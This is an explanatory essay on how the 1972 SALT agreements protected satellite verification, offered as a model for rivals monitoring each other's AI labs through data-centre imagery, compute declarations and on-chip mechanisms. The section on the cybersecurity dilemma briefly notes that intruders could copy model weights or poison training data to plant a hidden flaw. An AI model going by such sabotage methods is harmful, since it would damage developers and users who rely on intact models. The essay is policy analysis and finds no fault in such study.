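# Cold War non-interference with national technical means as a model for consensual AI monitoring

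## The problem of watching a rival's AI laboratories

Most of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are in the United States or China, and each government has strong reasons to find out how advanced the other country's developers are. One way is to hack into their networks. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear missiles. From 1972 they partly addressed it by promising not to interfere with the satellites and other remote instruments that each used to check the other's compliance with arms treaties. Could two rivals today agree on ways to watch each other's AI development, so that neither needs to break into the other's laboratories?

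The answer depends a good deal on what there is to watch, which means starting with what an AI developer does.

### What goes into a frontier training run

An AI model of the kind behind modern chatbots is a very long list of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the finished weights has the model. A training run is the computation that sets the weights. It repeatedly measures how badly the model predicts enormous amounts of text and other data, then adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. A "frontier" run aims to produce a model about as capable as any in existence.

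A run like that takes AI chips (processors designed for AI calculations), electricity, buildings to house and cool the chips, staff, and algorithms (the methods staff have developed for getting a better model from the same amount of computation). In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that hardware made up 47–67% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4, research staff 29–49%, and energy only 2–6%. It put the developer Anthropic's 2025 expenses at about $9.7 billion, made up of $4.1 billion for research and development computing, $2.7 billion for running finished models, and $2.9 billion for staff, a category that seems to include some other costs.

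The final training run is a small part of the cost of developing an AI model. OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and Epoch AI estimated that only about $500 million of it went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to scaling experiments, generating training data and basic research. That is one company in one year, but if it is at all typical, a watcher who detected every large training run would still miss most of the work that made those runs possible. A competitor who learned the results of that work could also repeat the run for a fraction of the original cost, so rivals have good reason to steal them.

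Algorithms matter for another reason. According to RAND, an American research organisation, the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Over two years that comes to three halvings, so the same chips could do the work of eight times as many. A government that counted a rival's chips perfectly and knew nothing about its algorithms could therefore be badly wrong about what the rival could build. (The error would usually be smaller than eightfold, since the government's own researchers find many of the same improvements.)

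### What shows from outside

Satellite images show buildings and power equipment well, but chips only indirectly. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts estimate the size of an AI data centre from commercial satellite images, building permits and company statements. They look first for features that distinguish a data centre from a warehouse: cooling units on the roof or beside the walls, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. They use the number and size of the cooling fans to estimate how much heat the site can remove, and therefore how much power its computers can draw. They then divide that figure by the power one chip needs, including its share of the surrounding servers and networking, to get a rough chip count. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity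 given in a permit document.

The method has also been used on a site in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of power for its computers and chips equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The biggest sites take a little under two years to go from empty land to operation, which leaves plenty of time for satellites to photograph them. None of this takes secret equipment, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* mentions a firm that sells its own satellite-based estimates to companies.

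The results are rough, though. Epoch AI estimates that its power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. Its analysts once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for its size, because they had mistaken one kind of cooling unit for another. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious cooling fans outside. Smaller sites are easy to miss, and in late 2026 the group estimated that its database covered about 46% of the world's AI compute (the processing power used to train or run AI), with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Intelligence services presumably do better with their own satellites, but walls and roofs limit what they can see too.

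Activity inside a data centre is much harder to observe. Even with a perfect estimate of a site, Epoch AI sometimes cannot tell who uses it or how much of it they use, because rental deals between AI companies and data centre owners are often secret. A building full of chips that train a new model also looks much like one full of chips that answer customers' questions. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service.

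Outsiders can track staff only partly, by reading researchers' papers and noticing when they change jobs. Algorithms are the least visible until somebody publishes them. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, having built it for considerably less than American frontier models cost, senior US policymakers said they were surprised. AI Frontiers interprets this as a sign that chips and data centres alone are poor guides to progress. That seems right, although one surprise is little evidence of how often others will occur.

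### The cybersecurity dilemma

When a state can't learn enough about a rival's AI laboratories from outside, it has a reason to intrude, which can create what international relations scholars call a security dilemma. In a security dilemma, one state takes steps to protect itself, other states see those steps as a threat, and their response leaves everyone less safe. *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (Buchanan, 2017) applies the idea to hacking. A state that hacks a rival's network only to gather information looks the same as one preparing an attack, so each side's efforts to protect itself alarm the other. The book covers intrusions into important networks generally, but the reasoning extends quite easily to AI developers.

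Suppose the intelligence service of country A wants to know whether a developer in country B is about to train a model far ahead of anything A has. It must start work before a crisis, because its hackers need time to gain access, study the target and tailor their tools, as Buchanan explains in a summary of the book.

A's motive may be purely defensive. Leaked documents show that the US National Security Agency (NSA), to help fend off a group of Chinese hackers, broke into five of the computers the group worked from. Buchanan lists what the agency found, all of it useful for protecting American networks, including the group's future targets and the source code of its tools.

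B's security team now discovers an intruder with access to the machines that hold the training code and perhaps the weights. A's hackers would want to read test results and research notes to judge how advanced the model is. With the same access, they might be able to copy the weights, or corrupt the training data so that the model performs worse or has a hidden flaw. Gaining access takes most of the effort. Buchanan points out that the hackers who wiped data at Saudi Aramco, Sony and the Sands casino company needed no more access than a defensive intrusion requires.

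B's leaders then have to guess what A wanted. According to Buchanan, their guess will depend on how much they trust A, how important the network is, and how threatening they find hacking in general. If the network belongs to a leading AI laboratory and the two governments have relations like those between Washington and Beijing, each of these factors makes B's leaders more likely to assume the worst.

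A's planners can expect B to treat any intrusion it discovers as theft or sabotage, whatever they intended, so they have good reason to hide the intrusion well and little reason to hold back just to look harmless. B, meanwhile, wants to know what A's hackers are after, and the surest way to find out is to break into A's networks.

AI makes this worse because a spy who reads a rival's algorithm to judge how good it is then has the algorithm, whereas a photograph of a missile silo does not give the photographer a missile. AI Frontiers describes a fine line between spying to monitor a rival's progress and stealing the secrets to get there first, but a hacker inside an AI company may be unable to separate the two.

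Better security at AI laboratories would not settle the matter either. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against an American race to superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans in nearly every field), warns that rivals may keep pace with the American project through espionage or, if espionage fails, turn to military force. Some strategists propose that states deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead, but this also requires a way to see when a project has reached that point.

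Scholars dispute how much danger there is in practice. In *Roundtable 10-6* (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018), a discussion of the book, the political scientist Jon Lindsay accepted that states have strong incentives to hack each other but thought it a leap to conclude that the hacking destabilises relations between them. He cited war games in which American officials and officers declined to use cyber operations early in a crisis because they seemed too provocative, and later because they seemed too weak. States that suffer serious hacks have mostly responded with sanctions or restrained covert measures, or not at all. A hacker who damages a system also gives away their access to it, so a spy who is gathering useful information has a reason to leave the system intact.

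In the same exchange Buchanan conceded that no state had yet answered a cyber attack with a military strike. This reassured him less than it did Lindsay, because governments do misread intrusions. In 1998 top US officials feared that a break-in at American military networks was preparation for a crippling attack by Saddam Hussein's hackers, but the culprits were three teenagers and a twenty-year-old. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), an article on a possible crisis between the United States and China, describes the same split among scholars: preparations for a cyber attack are hard to tell from espionage, but there is little evidence that this leads to escalation.

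The ambiguity is well established, but the escalation is mostly a fear about a crisis that has not happened. Lindsay's point about the spy who leaves things alone is less reassuring for AI, because copying a model's weights breaks nothing and would still be among the worst losses a developer could suffer.

Rebecca Slayton, another reviewer in the roundtable of Nye and colleagues, raised an objection that applies more directly to any AI agreement. She wrote that states hack for many reasons besides protecting themselves, and that Chinese industrial espionage aims at economic and sometimes military gain. If she is right, agreed monitoring could remove only the motive to hack for warning, and a state that wants a rival's algorithms for its own use would still have a reason to hack.

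### Four ways of learning about a rival

A government that wants to know about a rival's AI work, or about its missiles, can go about it in four ways:

- Open sources are whatever the rival or its companies publish or let slip: research papers, released models, building permits, job advertisements, boasts by chief executives.
- Remote instruments, such as satellites, radars and signal receivers, gather information from a distance without anyone setting foot in the place. They need no permission, though the other side can try to blind them or hide from them.
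- Access by consent means that the rival agrees to show something. It might hand over a list of its data centres, admit inspectors, or accept a device that reports what a chip is doing.
- Covert collection means gathering information in secret and without consent, by agents, taps or hacking.

The boundaries have moved over time. Satellite images were once among a state's most closely guarded secrets, and now anyone with enough money can buy them.

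Remote instruments are almost useless for assessing hacking tools. A state can follow an enemy's troop movements by satellite, but Kello (2017), in *The Security Dilemma of Cyberspace*, argues that it can assess an enemy's cyber weapons only by getting deep into the enemy's networks. AI development lies somewhere between the two, because satellites can photograph data centres but not algorithms. This partial visibility may be dangerous. According to Slayton's summary of the book, Buchanan argues that the situation is most dangerous when states know something about each other's capabilities but remain quite unsure about the rest.

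In the arms treaties of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union treated remote instruments as a legitimate part of an agreement between enemies. Satellites could photograph a country without its consent, but a treaty could change how that country responded. Each side accepted that the other would check compliance with its "national technical means" (NTM), a deliberately vague term for a state's own remote instruments, which the treaties never listed. Each promised not to interfere with the other's instruments or use deliberate concealment to defeat them, though this protection did not extend to agents or wiretaps. The promises were meant to let each side look without provoking the other and be fairly sure of seeing what it needed to see.

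The case for using non-interference as a model for AI monitoring rests partly on the historical claim that the treaties reduced the need for covert collection. This is harder to establish than it may appear, because a government can need spies less and still employ just as many, and because the treaties covered only certain weapons while spies sought information on much more. A better test is to compare what protected satellites could reveal about the weapons the treaties limited with what a state would otherwise have had to learn from agents or tapped communications.

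The other claim is that compute declarations and on-chip mechanisms could in future do for AI what protected satellites are supposed to have done for missiles. A compute declaration is a statement to another party of where AI chips are, how many there are and what large runs they perform. An on-chip mechanism is a function built into the chip that reports or limits its location or use. Both are forms of access by consent, so a government must do more than tolerate a satellite overhead. Both also deal with hardware, and could succeed completely while the algorithms stayed hidden. Proposals start with hardware because it is easier to monitor. Kello observes that code has almost no mass, which makes limits on it very hard to verify, while AI chips are physical objects that need buildings and a great deal of electricity.

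## 1955 to 1972: from forbidden overflights to protected satellites

Seventeen years before the superpowers promised to leave each other's satellites alone, the Soviet Union turned down a gentler arrangement. At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the two countries exchange complete blueprints of their military establishments and let each other's aircraft photograph them. The proposal became known as Open Skies. Nikita Khrushchev, the leader of the Soviet Communist Party, told Eisenhower after the session that it was a scheme for spying, and Moscow never accepted it. (A treaty of the same name, signed in 1992, did eventually allow such flights.)

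Khrushchev's suspicion was reasonable. Soviet planners could already learn a great deal about American bases from newspapers, maps and congressional hearings, while the Soviet Union kept most of its military sites secret. The Americans would have learned far more from the exchange than the Soviets would, including where to aim their bombs. The exchange would also have exposed Soviet weakness, because American estimates in the mid-1950s greatly exaggerated the growth of the Soviet bomber force. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), a commentary on what arms control can teach about AI, cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on the general problem that the access a state needs to check its rival's compliance can also reveal vulnerabilities that it could exploit in a war.

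The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had already ordered the U-2, an aircraft meant to fly over the Soviet Union without its permission. It flew above 20 kilometres, higher than Soviet fighters could climb, and from July 1956 its pilots photographed Soviet military sites. Soviet radar operators tracked the flights and Moscow protested in diplomatic notes, but for almost four years Soviet forces could not reach the aircraft. On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile hit one deep inside the country. American officials claimed that a weather research plane had strayed off course, and Khrushchev then revealed that the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, was alive and in Soviet custody.

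A summit in Paris collapsed two weeks later, although Eisenhower had already stopped the flights. On 18 May the Soviet foreign minister complained to the UN Security Council, which voted down a Soviet resolution condemning the overflights. The vote did not give anyone a right to fly over the Soviet Union, because a state controls the airspace above its territory and a foreign military aircraft that enters without permission breaks the law.

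### Satellites and the Soviet objection

Nobody had settled whether the same rule applied in orbit. In October 1957 the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite, Sputnik, which passed over most of the inhabited world, without asking other countries for permission. In 1961 a delegate told a UN General Assembly committee that no state had objected to satellites orbiting freely, so governments seemed to accept tacitly that sovereignty stopped where the atmosphere ended.

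By then the United States had begun to take photographs from orbit. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, a history based on declassified files, dates the first success to August 1960, a little over three months after the loss of Powers's aircraft. The satellite, part of a programme called CORONA, circled the Earth for about a day and dropped its film in a capsule. Analysts in Washington might wait several more days to see the pictures, which showed buildings, submarines, aircraft and tanks, but few technical details. From 1963 another type of satellite, GAMBIT, took close-ups about as good as the U-2's. CORONA searched huge areas for targets, and GAMBIT then photographed a few of them in enough detail for analysts to estimate things such as a missile's range.

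President John F. Kennedy put the whole satellite reconnaissance programme under strict secrecy. According to Richelson (2007), in *Declassifying the “Fact of” Satellite Reconnaissance*, a collection of US government records, Kennedy feared that after shooting down the U-2, the Soviets would interfere with American satellites, especially if Washington openly admitted to spying from space. Some of his advisers disagreed, arguing that secrecy would make it easier for critics to portray the programme as illicit.

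The Soviet Union tried to have satellite reconnaissance declared illicit. In 1962 its diplomats at the United Nations proposed a set of principles for outer space, one of which held that using satellites to collect intelligence on foreign territory was incompatible with humanity's aims in space. They kept that wording in the spring of 1963 and added, in a separate draft on returning lost spacecraft, that no country should have to give back a vehicle carrying spying equipment. In December 1963 the General Assembly unanimously passed a compromise declaration of legal principles for space that left out the Soviet ban.

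The Soviet Union probably dropped its objection to satellite reconnaissance because it had acquired reconnaissance satellites of its own. This is the usual explanation, and Richelson writes that the loud Soviet opposition faded after the country began to launch them. The change took years, however. The first Soviet photographic satellite flew in 1962, and Soviet diplomats were still arguing against spying from space in 1965.

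F. Ned Hand, an Air Force colonel who represented the Pentagon in the American delegation, reported in *Fall 1965 Meeting of the Legal Subcommittee* (1965) that the Soviet bloc now relied on the general language of the 1963 declaration, such as its requirement that states act in space for the benefit of all mankind and in accordance with international law. The Soviets wanted the duty to return astronauts and spacecraft to apply only to launches that complied with the declaration. A Hungarian delegate argued that an astronaut on a non-peaceful mission was simply a soldier or a spy.

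Hand advised against accepting the wording, although it looked harmless and he thought the State Department might be tempted. If the United States agreed that some launches fell outside the declaration, he argued, it would come close to admitting that the legality of its own satellites was an open question. He also feared that the Soviet bloc, the neutral countries and newly independent states would together pass a resolution against observation satellites. He admitted that the American case for a "right to peek" was not popular at the UN.

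His fear did not come true. In 1967 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Outer Space Treaty, which banned nuclear weapons in orbit and left states free to use space without each other's permission. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security* interprets the treaty as a trade in which the United States accepted restrictions in return for the legal right to fly reconnaissance satellites over other countries. The treaty does not mention reconnaissance, though, so the right rests on the general freedom to use space and on governments no longer contesting it.

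Between 1955 and the late 1960s, Moscow's position became easier to give up. In 1955 Eisenhower asked for photographs that the United States did not have. A decade later the Americans were taking them anyway, and a Soviet refusal would have kept very little hidden. Soviet leaders also had satellites they wanted to keep.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, which satellites alone could not verify. Explosions in the air or in space are hard to hide, and American Vela satellites, which watched for the flash, soon became in effect the first satellites used to verify a treaty. But seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so someone would have to inspect the site of a suspicious tremor.

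Daley recounts that Khrushchev offered three such inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. He points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not seismologists' calculations. The Soviets also had to consider that an inspector might use the visit to spy. Disagreements about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording were obstacles too.

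American opponents of a total test ban also argued that a country could cheat by setting off a bomb in a large enough underground cavity, which would weaken the tremor. The historian Nancy Gallagher has studied this argument, and Daley retells it. The effect was real, but how much it would help a cheat depended on the geology, the digging and any other traces the test left. Opponents of a ban assumed the most favourable conditions for cheating, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the risk of getting caught.

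The treaty that the two governments signed with Britain in August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could check from a distance. It allowed underground tests, the only kind that required on-site inspections to verify. This is a fairly discouraging precedent for monitoring activities that take place indoors.

### Writing satellites into a treaty

By the time the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969, American intelligence analysts were confident that they could detect new Soviet missiles. A 1968 report stated flatly that the Soviets had established no new intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) complexes in the past year. According to a CIA history quoted in The Space Review, the analysts dared to write this because they believed CORONA would have photographed any new missiles. CIA director Richard Helms said in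 1972 that this confidence had allowed President Richard Nixon to enter the talks.

People at the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the secret agency that ran the satellites, were less sure. The NRO sent officers to follow the preparations for the talks, and one complained of "patent optimism" about verification in the drafts. He wrote that other agencies had been speaking for the NRO about what its satellites could do.

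The talks also gave the NRO a strong argument for more satellite reconnaissance and more money. In 1969 the Nixon administration cancelled HEXAGON, a new satellite meant to combine CORONA's wide coverage with GAMBIT's sharpness. CIA officials protested that all the American proposals for SALT relied on HEXAGON being available, and Nixon reversed the decision. NRO planners estimated that in the worst case, monitoring a treaty would require six HEXAGON and six GAMBIT missions a year instead of four of each, at an extra cost of $96 million for HEXAGON and $48 million for GAMBIT.

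A badly drafted arms limit could have accidentally banned reconnaissance satellites. American officials considered a ban on testing missiles that carry several warheads and send each to a different target (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs). Forbidding any launch that released several objects in space would have made such a ban simple to check. But reconnaissance satellites also released several objects, because they returned their film in capsules, and HEXAGON would carry four. Colonel Lew Allen of the NRO looked for a measurable difference between a film capsule and a warhead. He considered when and where a vehicle released them, how much they weighed, how quickly the air slowed them and how they propelled themselves, and concluded that none of these would support a precise, verifiable ban.

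Toward the end of 1970 American negotiators reported that the Soviets, too, now wanted to protect their satellites. The negotiators described an implied understanding that neither side would interfere with the other's "national means" or deliberately hide things in ways that departed from its own established building practices. Both ideas went into the treaty in almost that form.

That autumn, though, the Soviet Union had tested anti-satellite weapons in orbit, and French newspapers reported that somebody had interfered with an American satellite. The NRO found no sign of it, but the reports worried NATO officials, who wanted a specific promise of non-interference.

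### The clauses of 1972

On 26 May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited the systems each side could build to shoot down incoming missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for offensive missiles. Article XII of the ABM Treaty and Article V of the Interim Agreement contain the same three paragraphs, differing only in the name of the agreement. According to the State Department's account in the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, these paragraphs resulted from officials' intensive research before 1972 on ways to verify limits without access to the other side's territory.

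Under paragraph 1, each side "shall use" the national technical means of verification (NTM) at its disposal to provide assurance of compliance, "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear security, summarises the paragraph as saying that the parties were "entitled" to use NTM, but the text is phrased as a duty. This made little practical difference, since neither government needed encouragement to monitor the other. However, the Soviet Union could hardly object in principle to American monitoring that it had agreed the Americans "shall" carry out.

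The condition about international law matters more. There was little remaining dispute that a satellite in orbit met it. A ship or aircraft listening from in or over international waters also met it, as did a ground station in a third country if the host agreed. A U-2 over Soviet territory did not meet it, so Article XII would not have protected Powers's flight.

The agreements left the term NTM vague because neither government wanted to state publicly that it operated spy satellites. The notes accompanying the treaty, *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), give a few hints of what it covered. In them, the two sides agreed not to build very powerful radars of a certain type except for a few purposes, including use as NTM, so the term evidently covered some ground-based radars. Soviet negotiators also used the idea when it suited them. For example, when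 the Americans wanted to list each side's current test ranges for anti-missile systems, the Soviet delegation replied that national means were enough to identify them.

In paragraph 2, the non-interference clause, each side promised not to interfere with the other's NTM "operating in accordance with paragraph 1". The clause therefore protected only instruments used lawfully and to check the treaty. This limit was hard to apply because a satellite that photographed missile silos in the morning might photograph a tank factory in the afternoon, and blinding it then would probably also stop it from photographing the silos.

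The negotiators did not define interference. Destroying or blinding a satellite surely counted, but it was less clear whether building a weapon that could do so also counted. The Space Review lists this among the questions that troubled American intelligence agencies in later decades.

In paragraph 3, the concealment ban, each party promised not to use "deliberate concealment measures" that impede verification by NTM. The ban applied only to deliberate measures that made it harder to check compliance with that particular agreement, so a country could still hide a new tank, a code or a fighter aircraft. It was less clear whether a country could hide the signals that a missile radioed to the ground during a test, and this became a bitter dispute later in the decade.

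The paragraph ends by exempting "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices" from the ban. A shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could go on doing so, but the other side had grounds to object if a yard put a new roof over a dock where submarines had always been in the open. The baseline was each side's practice in 1972, which worked tolerably well because both governments had years of photographs showing what that practice was.

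The exemption still left room for dispute over whether a practice was an existing one or a new form of concealment. Six days before the signing, the American delegation formally stressed the importance of Article V of the Interim Agreement, particularly for submarines being fitted out or berthed in port. The Soviets did not join this statement of American concern, so it did not bind them.

### Did the treaties legalise surveillance?

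The 1972 agreements protected only instruments that already complied with international law, so they could not be what made spying by satellite legal. The common claim that they "legalised" it is therefore only half true. By 1972, governments had tolerated satellites overhead for more than a decade.

American officials disagreed among themselves about what Article XII had achieved. The American negotiators had planned to state for the record that neither side would need to change its current NTM practices. The Soviets had at first agreed to stay silent, which would have let the statement stand. On 2 February 1972 they changed their minds and said that if the Americans made the statement, they would reply that Article XII was adequate on its own.

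According to The Space Review, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted both sides to agree that current practices were legal. The Secretary of Defense's office wanted at least a formal statement for the record. The State Department, the CIA and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted neither. Major Harold Coyle, who followed the talks for the NRO, speculated that without the statement the Soviets might one day challenge American satellites or American ground stations in other countries. The published statements that accompany the two agreements contain no such statement, so the Americans seem to have given way.

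Until 1972, a government that tolerated foreign satellites could change its mind. The 1972 clauses bound each superpower not to attack or jam the other's satellites while they checked the agreements, and neither could then plausibly call that work a hostile act. American writers had made a similar case well before the treaty. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Surveillance from Space*, for example, argued that a universal inspection system using satellites would be legal and that its information-gathering could not count as espionage. The 1972 clauses adopted part of this position, but only for two countries and a few types of weapon.

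The clauses were also more limited than the word "legalised" suggests. They bound only the United States and the Soviet Union, so China, for instance, had promised nothing. Either side could withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. The Interim Agreement was due to expire after five years, while the ABM Treaty had no end date and lasted until the United States left it in June 2002. Most importantly, the clauses neither made agents and telephone taps lawful nor required either side to give them up.

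The satellites remained an official secret even after the treaty protected them. In June 1972, Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird recommended that the government admit to having them. He wrote that their existence was widely known and that admitting it would help convince Congress that the United States could check compliance with the agreements without inspections. A memorandum from officials who advised him, *Revelation of "Fact Of" Satellite Reconnaissance*, described the United States as "critically dependent" on the satellites for verification but recommended against any public discussion of them.

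Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, decided against disclosure. On 16 June, Helms (1972) told the intelligence agencies in *Security Guidance Concerning National Technical Means of Verification of SALT Agreements* that the policy had not changed, although Nixon had just referred to satellites in an unclassified message to Congress.

By February 1973, Scientific American's *Reconnaissance and Arms Control* (1973) had described satellites as the chief means by which both countries checked the agreements. The U.S. government kept this officially secret until October 1978, when President Jimmy Carter admitted it to reassure the public about a new treaty. State Department officials then assessed the reaction, and Richelson reports that the harm some people had feared did not follow.

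### The Standing Consultative Commission

Photographs are often ambiguous, and a government that sees something odd needs a way to ask about it without publicly accusing the other side. Article XIII of the ABM Treaty therefore created the Standing Consultative Commission, which was also used for the Interim Agreement. Its tasks included considering questions about compliance and ambiguous situations, agreeing on how to dismantle old weapons, and discussing amendments. It was also to consider cases of unintended interference with NTM, so the negotiators evidently expected some accidents. The commission was set up at the end of 1972, with one commissioner from each country, and met in private.

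Suppose American analysts noticed a new cover over part of a Soviet missile base. The American commissioner could ask about it at the next session. The Soviet commissioner might answer that the cover was there to keep snow off fresh concrete and would soon be removed, and American satellites could then check whether it was. If the answer was unconvincing, the Americans could press the point, complain to the Soviet government at a higher level or, in the end, leave the treaty.

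The commission could do little more than talk. Its members could not order an inspection or rule that a country had broken the agreement, and each side provided information voluntarily. A precise complaint about a cover could also reveal how much detail the accusing side's satellites captured. NASA, the civilian space agency, had spotted part of this problem in 1969. It suggested building a separate, openly acknowledged satellite solely to verify a treaty, so that the United States could publicly justify a challenge even when it had learned of the violation from secret sources. The administration rejected the idea.

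### Counting missile silos

The bargain worked best for missile silos, deep concrete shafts that each hold one missile ready to launch. Under Article I of the Interim Agreement, neither side could start building additional fixed land-based ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972. The agreement does not state how many each side had. By the usual count, the United States had 1,054 and the Soviet Union about 1,600, including those under construction. Each government relied on its own count of the other's launchers.

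Silos are easy to count from space because they are large, stay in one place and take a long time to build. Workers have to dig the shaft, pour concrete, and lay roads and cables across what may have been empty steppe. Daley cites Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who make the same point by contrast with biological weapons. Few other things look like a missile field, but a fermenter might produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and it stands in a building full of legitimate trade secrets.

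Silos take so long to build that satellites can find them even if many photographs are bad. Suppose a silo takes eighteen months to build, satellites photograph each region every six months, and cloud ruins three pictures in ten. Each silo would be photographed three times, and the probability that all three pictures fail is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or just under 3%. To hide ten extra silos in different places, a country would need every picture of all ten to fail. The real odds of hiding them would be a bit better, since bad weather comes in long spells, but ten silos would add less than 1% to the Soviet total. To gain a meaningful advantage, the Soviet Union would have had to build so many that satellites could hardly have missed the construction.

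Missiles on trucks or trains are harder to count from satellite photographs. A launcher may move or be hidden under trees between passes, and two pictures of the same launcher can look like two launchers. The United States wanted to ban mobile ICBMs but could not get Soviet agreement, so it settled for a unilateral declaration that deploying them would be inconsistent with the objectives of the Interim Agreement.

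The Americans worried that the Soviets would replace light missiles with heavy ones, and the two sides agreed that modernisation would not significantly increase a silo's dimensions, meaning by more than 10–15%. The Federation of American Scientists, quoting an official transcript, reports that three days before the signing Brezhnev told Kissinger "very irritably", "You cannot put large missiles into small holes." Kissinger replied that it was more complicated than that.

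Kissinger was right about this. If the limit applied to both width and depth, a 10% increase in each would enlarge the hole's volume by a third, and a 15% increase by about half. The two sides also never agreed on a definition of a heavy missile.

Satellites could not see inside a missile, and missiles with one warhead could sit under the same silo lids as missiles with several. The Interim Agreement also put no limit on warheads. The United States was already deploying missiles with MIRVs, and the Soviet Union followed within a few years, so both sides could add warheads quickly without adding launchers.

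Satellites also could not count missiles stored in sheds or factories. The negotiators therefore limited launchers, which their instruments could count, on the reasonable assumption that a missile without a launcher was not much of a threat in the short run. They accepted that the number of launchers was an imperfect measure of what each side could do in a war.

The ABM Treaty had a similar gap. A new anti-missile base would be easy to see, but the Americans also feared that the Soviets would secretly upgrade ordinary anti-aircraft missiles to shoot down warheads. In August 1972 Allen, by then a general, wrote that such a disguised system "poses difficult problems". Photographs would be unlikely to identify it. Signals from its tests might not help either, because crews often fired anti-aircraft missiles without transmitting any. In that case the United States would have no grounds for protest.

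Two months later Coyle wrote that American collection would concentrate on threats to the United States "whether covered by treaty or not". He was thinking mainly of MIRVs and similar improvements, which were hard to verify and might never be covered by one. He still considered them important intelligence targets, and Article XII did not make them less important.

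## 1973 to 1986: disputes over concealment, and the spying that continued

An early dispute over the concealment ban concerned American missile silos. In 1973 the US Air Force began to strengthen the silos that held its Minuteman ICBMs, and crews worked under prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet (250 square metres). The shelters covered four to twelve silos at a time, each for ten days to four weeks. The Soviets complained that their satellites could not see the work underneath. The Americans replied that the shelters kept out the weather and that crews had used them since 1962, so they were a current construction practice, which the 1972 agreements exempted. But the earlier shelters had covered no more than 700 square feet, so the Soviet complaint had some merit.

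Sidney Graybeal, the first American commissioner on the Standing Consultative Commission, agreed. He told senators at a closed hearing, published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), that this was the only real and legitimate complaint the Soviets had made. In early 1977 the United States cut the size of the shelters by almost half. Carter and Brezhnev then settled the matter in a treaty signed in June 1979. Its text, in NTI's *SALT II* (1979), banned any shelter over an ICBM silo that impeded verification.

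American officials also complained. In 1974 they noticed the Soviets were hiding more and more of their work on strategic weapons, and they raised this in the commission early the next year. Analysts later concluded that the concealment had stopped growing, but not that it had ended. In 1977 the Americans saw a large net over a test silo that Soviet crews were rebuilding. The Soviets denied that the concealment ban covered test launchers, but they took the net down. SALT II explicitly extended the ban to testing.

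Some suspicions turned out to be mistaken. In 1973 American analysts found new silos of an unfamiliar design at Soviet missile bases. If the silos were for missiles, the Soviet Union was breaking the freeze on launchers. The Soviets said they were hardened launch-control posts. The Americans could easily count the silos, but they needed more discussion and more intelligence before they accepted this explanation.

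Soviet reports sometimes corrected American estimates. Under the Interim Agreement, the Soviet Union could put more than 740 missile launchers on submarines only if it dismantled an older launcher for each extra one. In 1975 American analysts expected it to report that it was six over the threshold, but it reported 23. Raymond McCrory of the CIA told the senators that his agency had checked the Soviet figure and found it correct, although the published transcript omits how. The Soviets had already begun to dismantle 34 launchers, so they were within the limit. The following year they missed the deadline for dismantling about 41 launchers, and admitted it before the Americans raised it. Graybeal called this breach of the dismantling procedures the only clear violation he knew of.

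Robert Buchheim, Graybeal's successor on the commission, said that the Soviets insisted on making roughly as many complaints about the United States as the Americans made about them. They asked, for example, about 177 old American Atlas and Titan launchers that the US government had abandoned or sold, some of them to farmers. The Americans supplied details and photographs of every one. According to Graybeal, a Soviet official could have walked up to the silos or looked up the sales in county records. Buchheim said that Moscow would never accept such methods for verifying a treaty and would insist on NTM.

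Officials disagreed about how well this worked. Buchheim, who was defending a treaty that the Senate was about to consider, told the committee that in every case the Soviets had stopped the practice in question or later information had removed the concern. A secret American paper at the Reagan Library came to nearly the opposite conclusion, that the United States had rarely managed to stop a breach even after confirming it. Buchheim's account covered the questions raised under SALT, most of which never became proven breaches, while the paper covered confirmed breaches, including those of other agreements.

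### What a missile's radio signals reveal

The hardest concealment dispute concerned telemetry, the radio signals a missile sends to the ground during a test flight. The signals carry instrument readings such as acceleration, engine pressure and fuel flow. Engineers rely on these readings because they won't recover most of the hardware. A foreign receiver can also pick up the signals if it has a clear line of sight to the missile.

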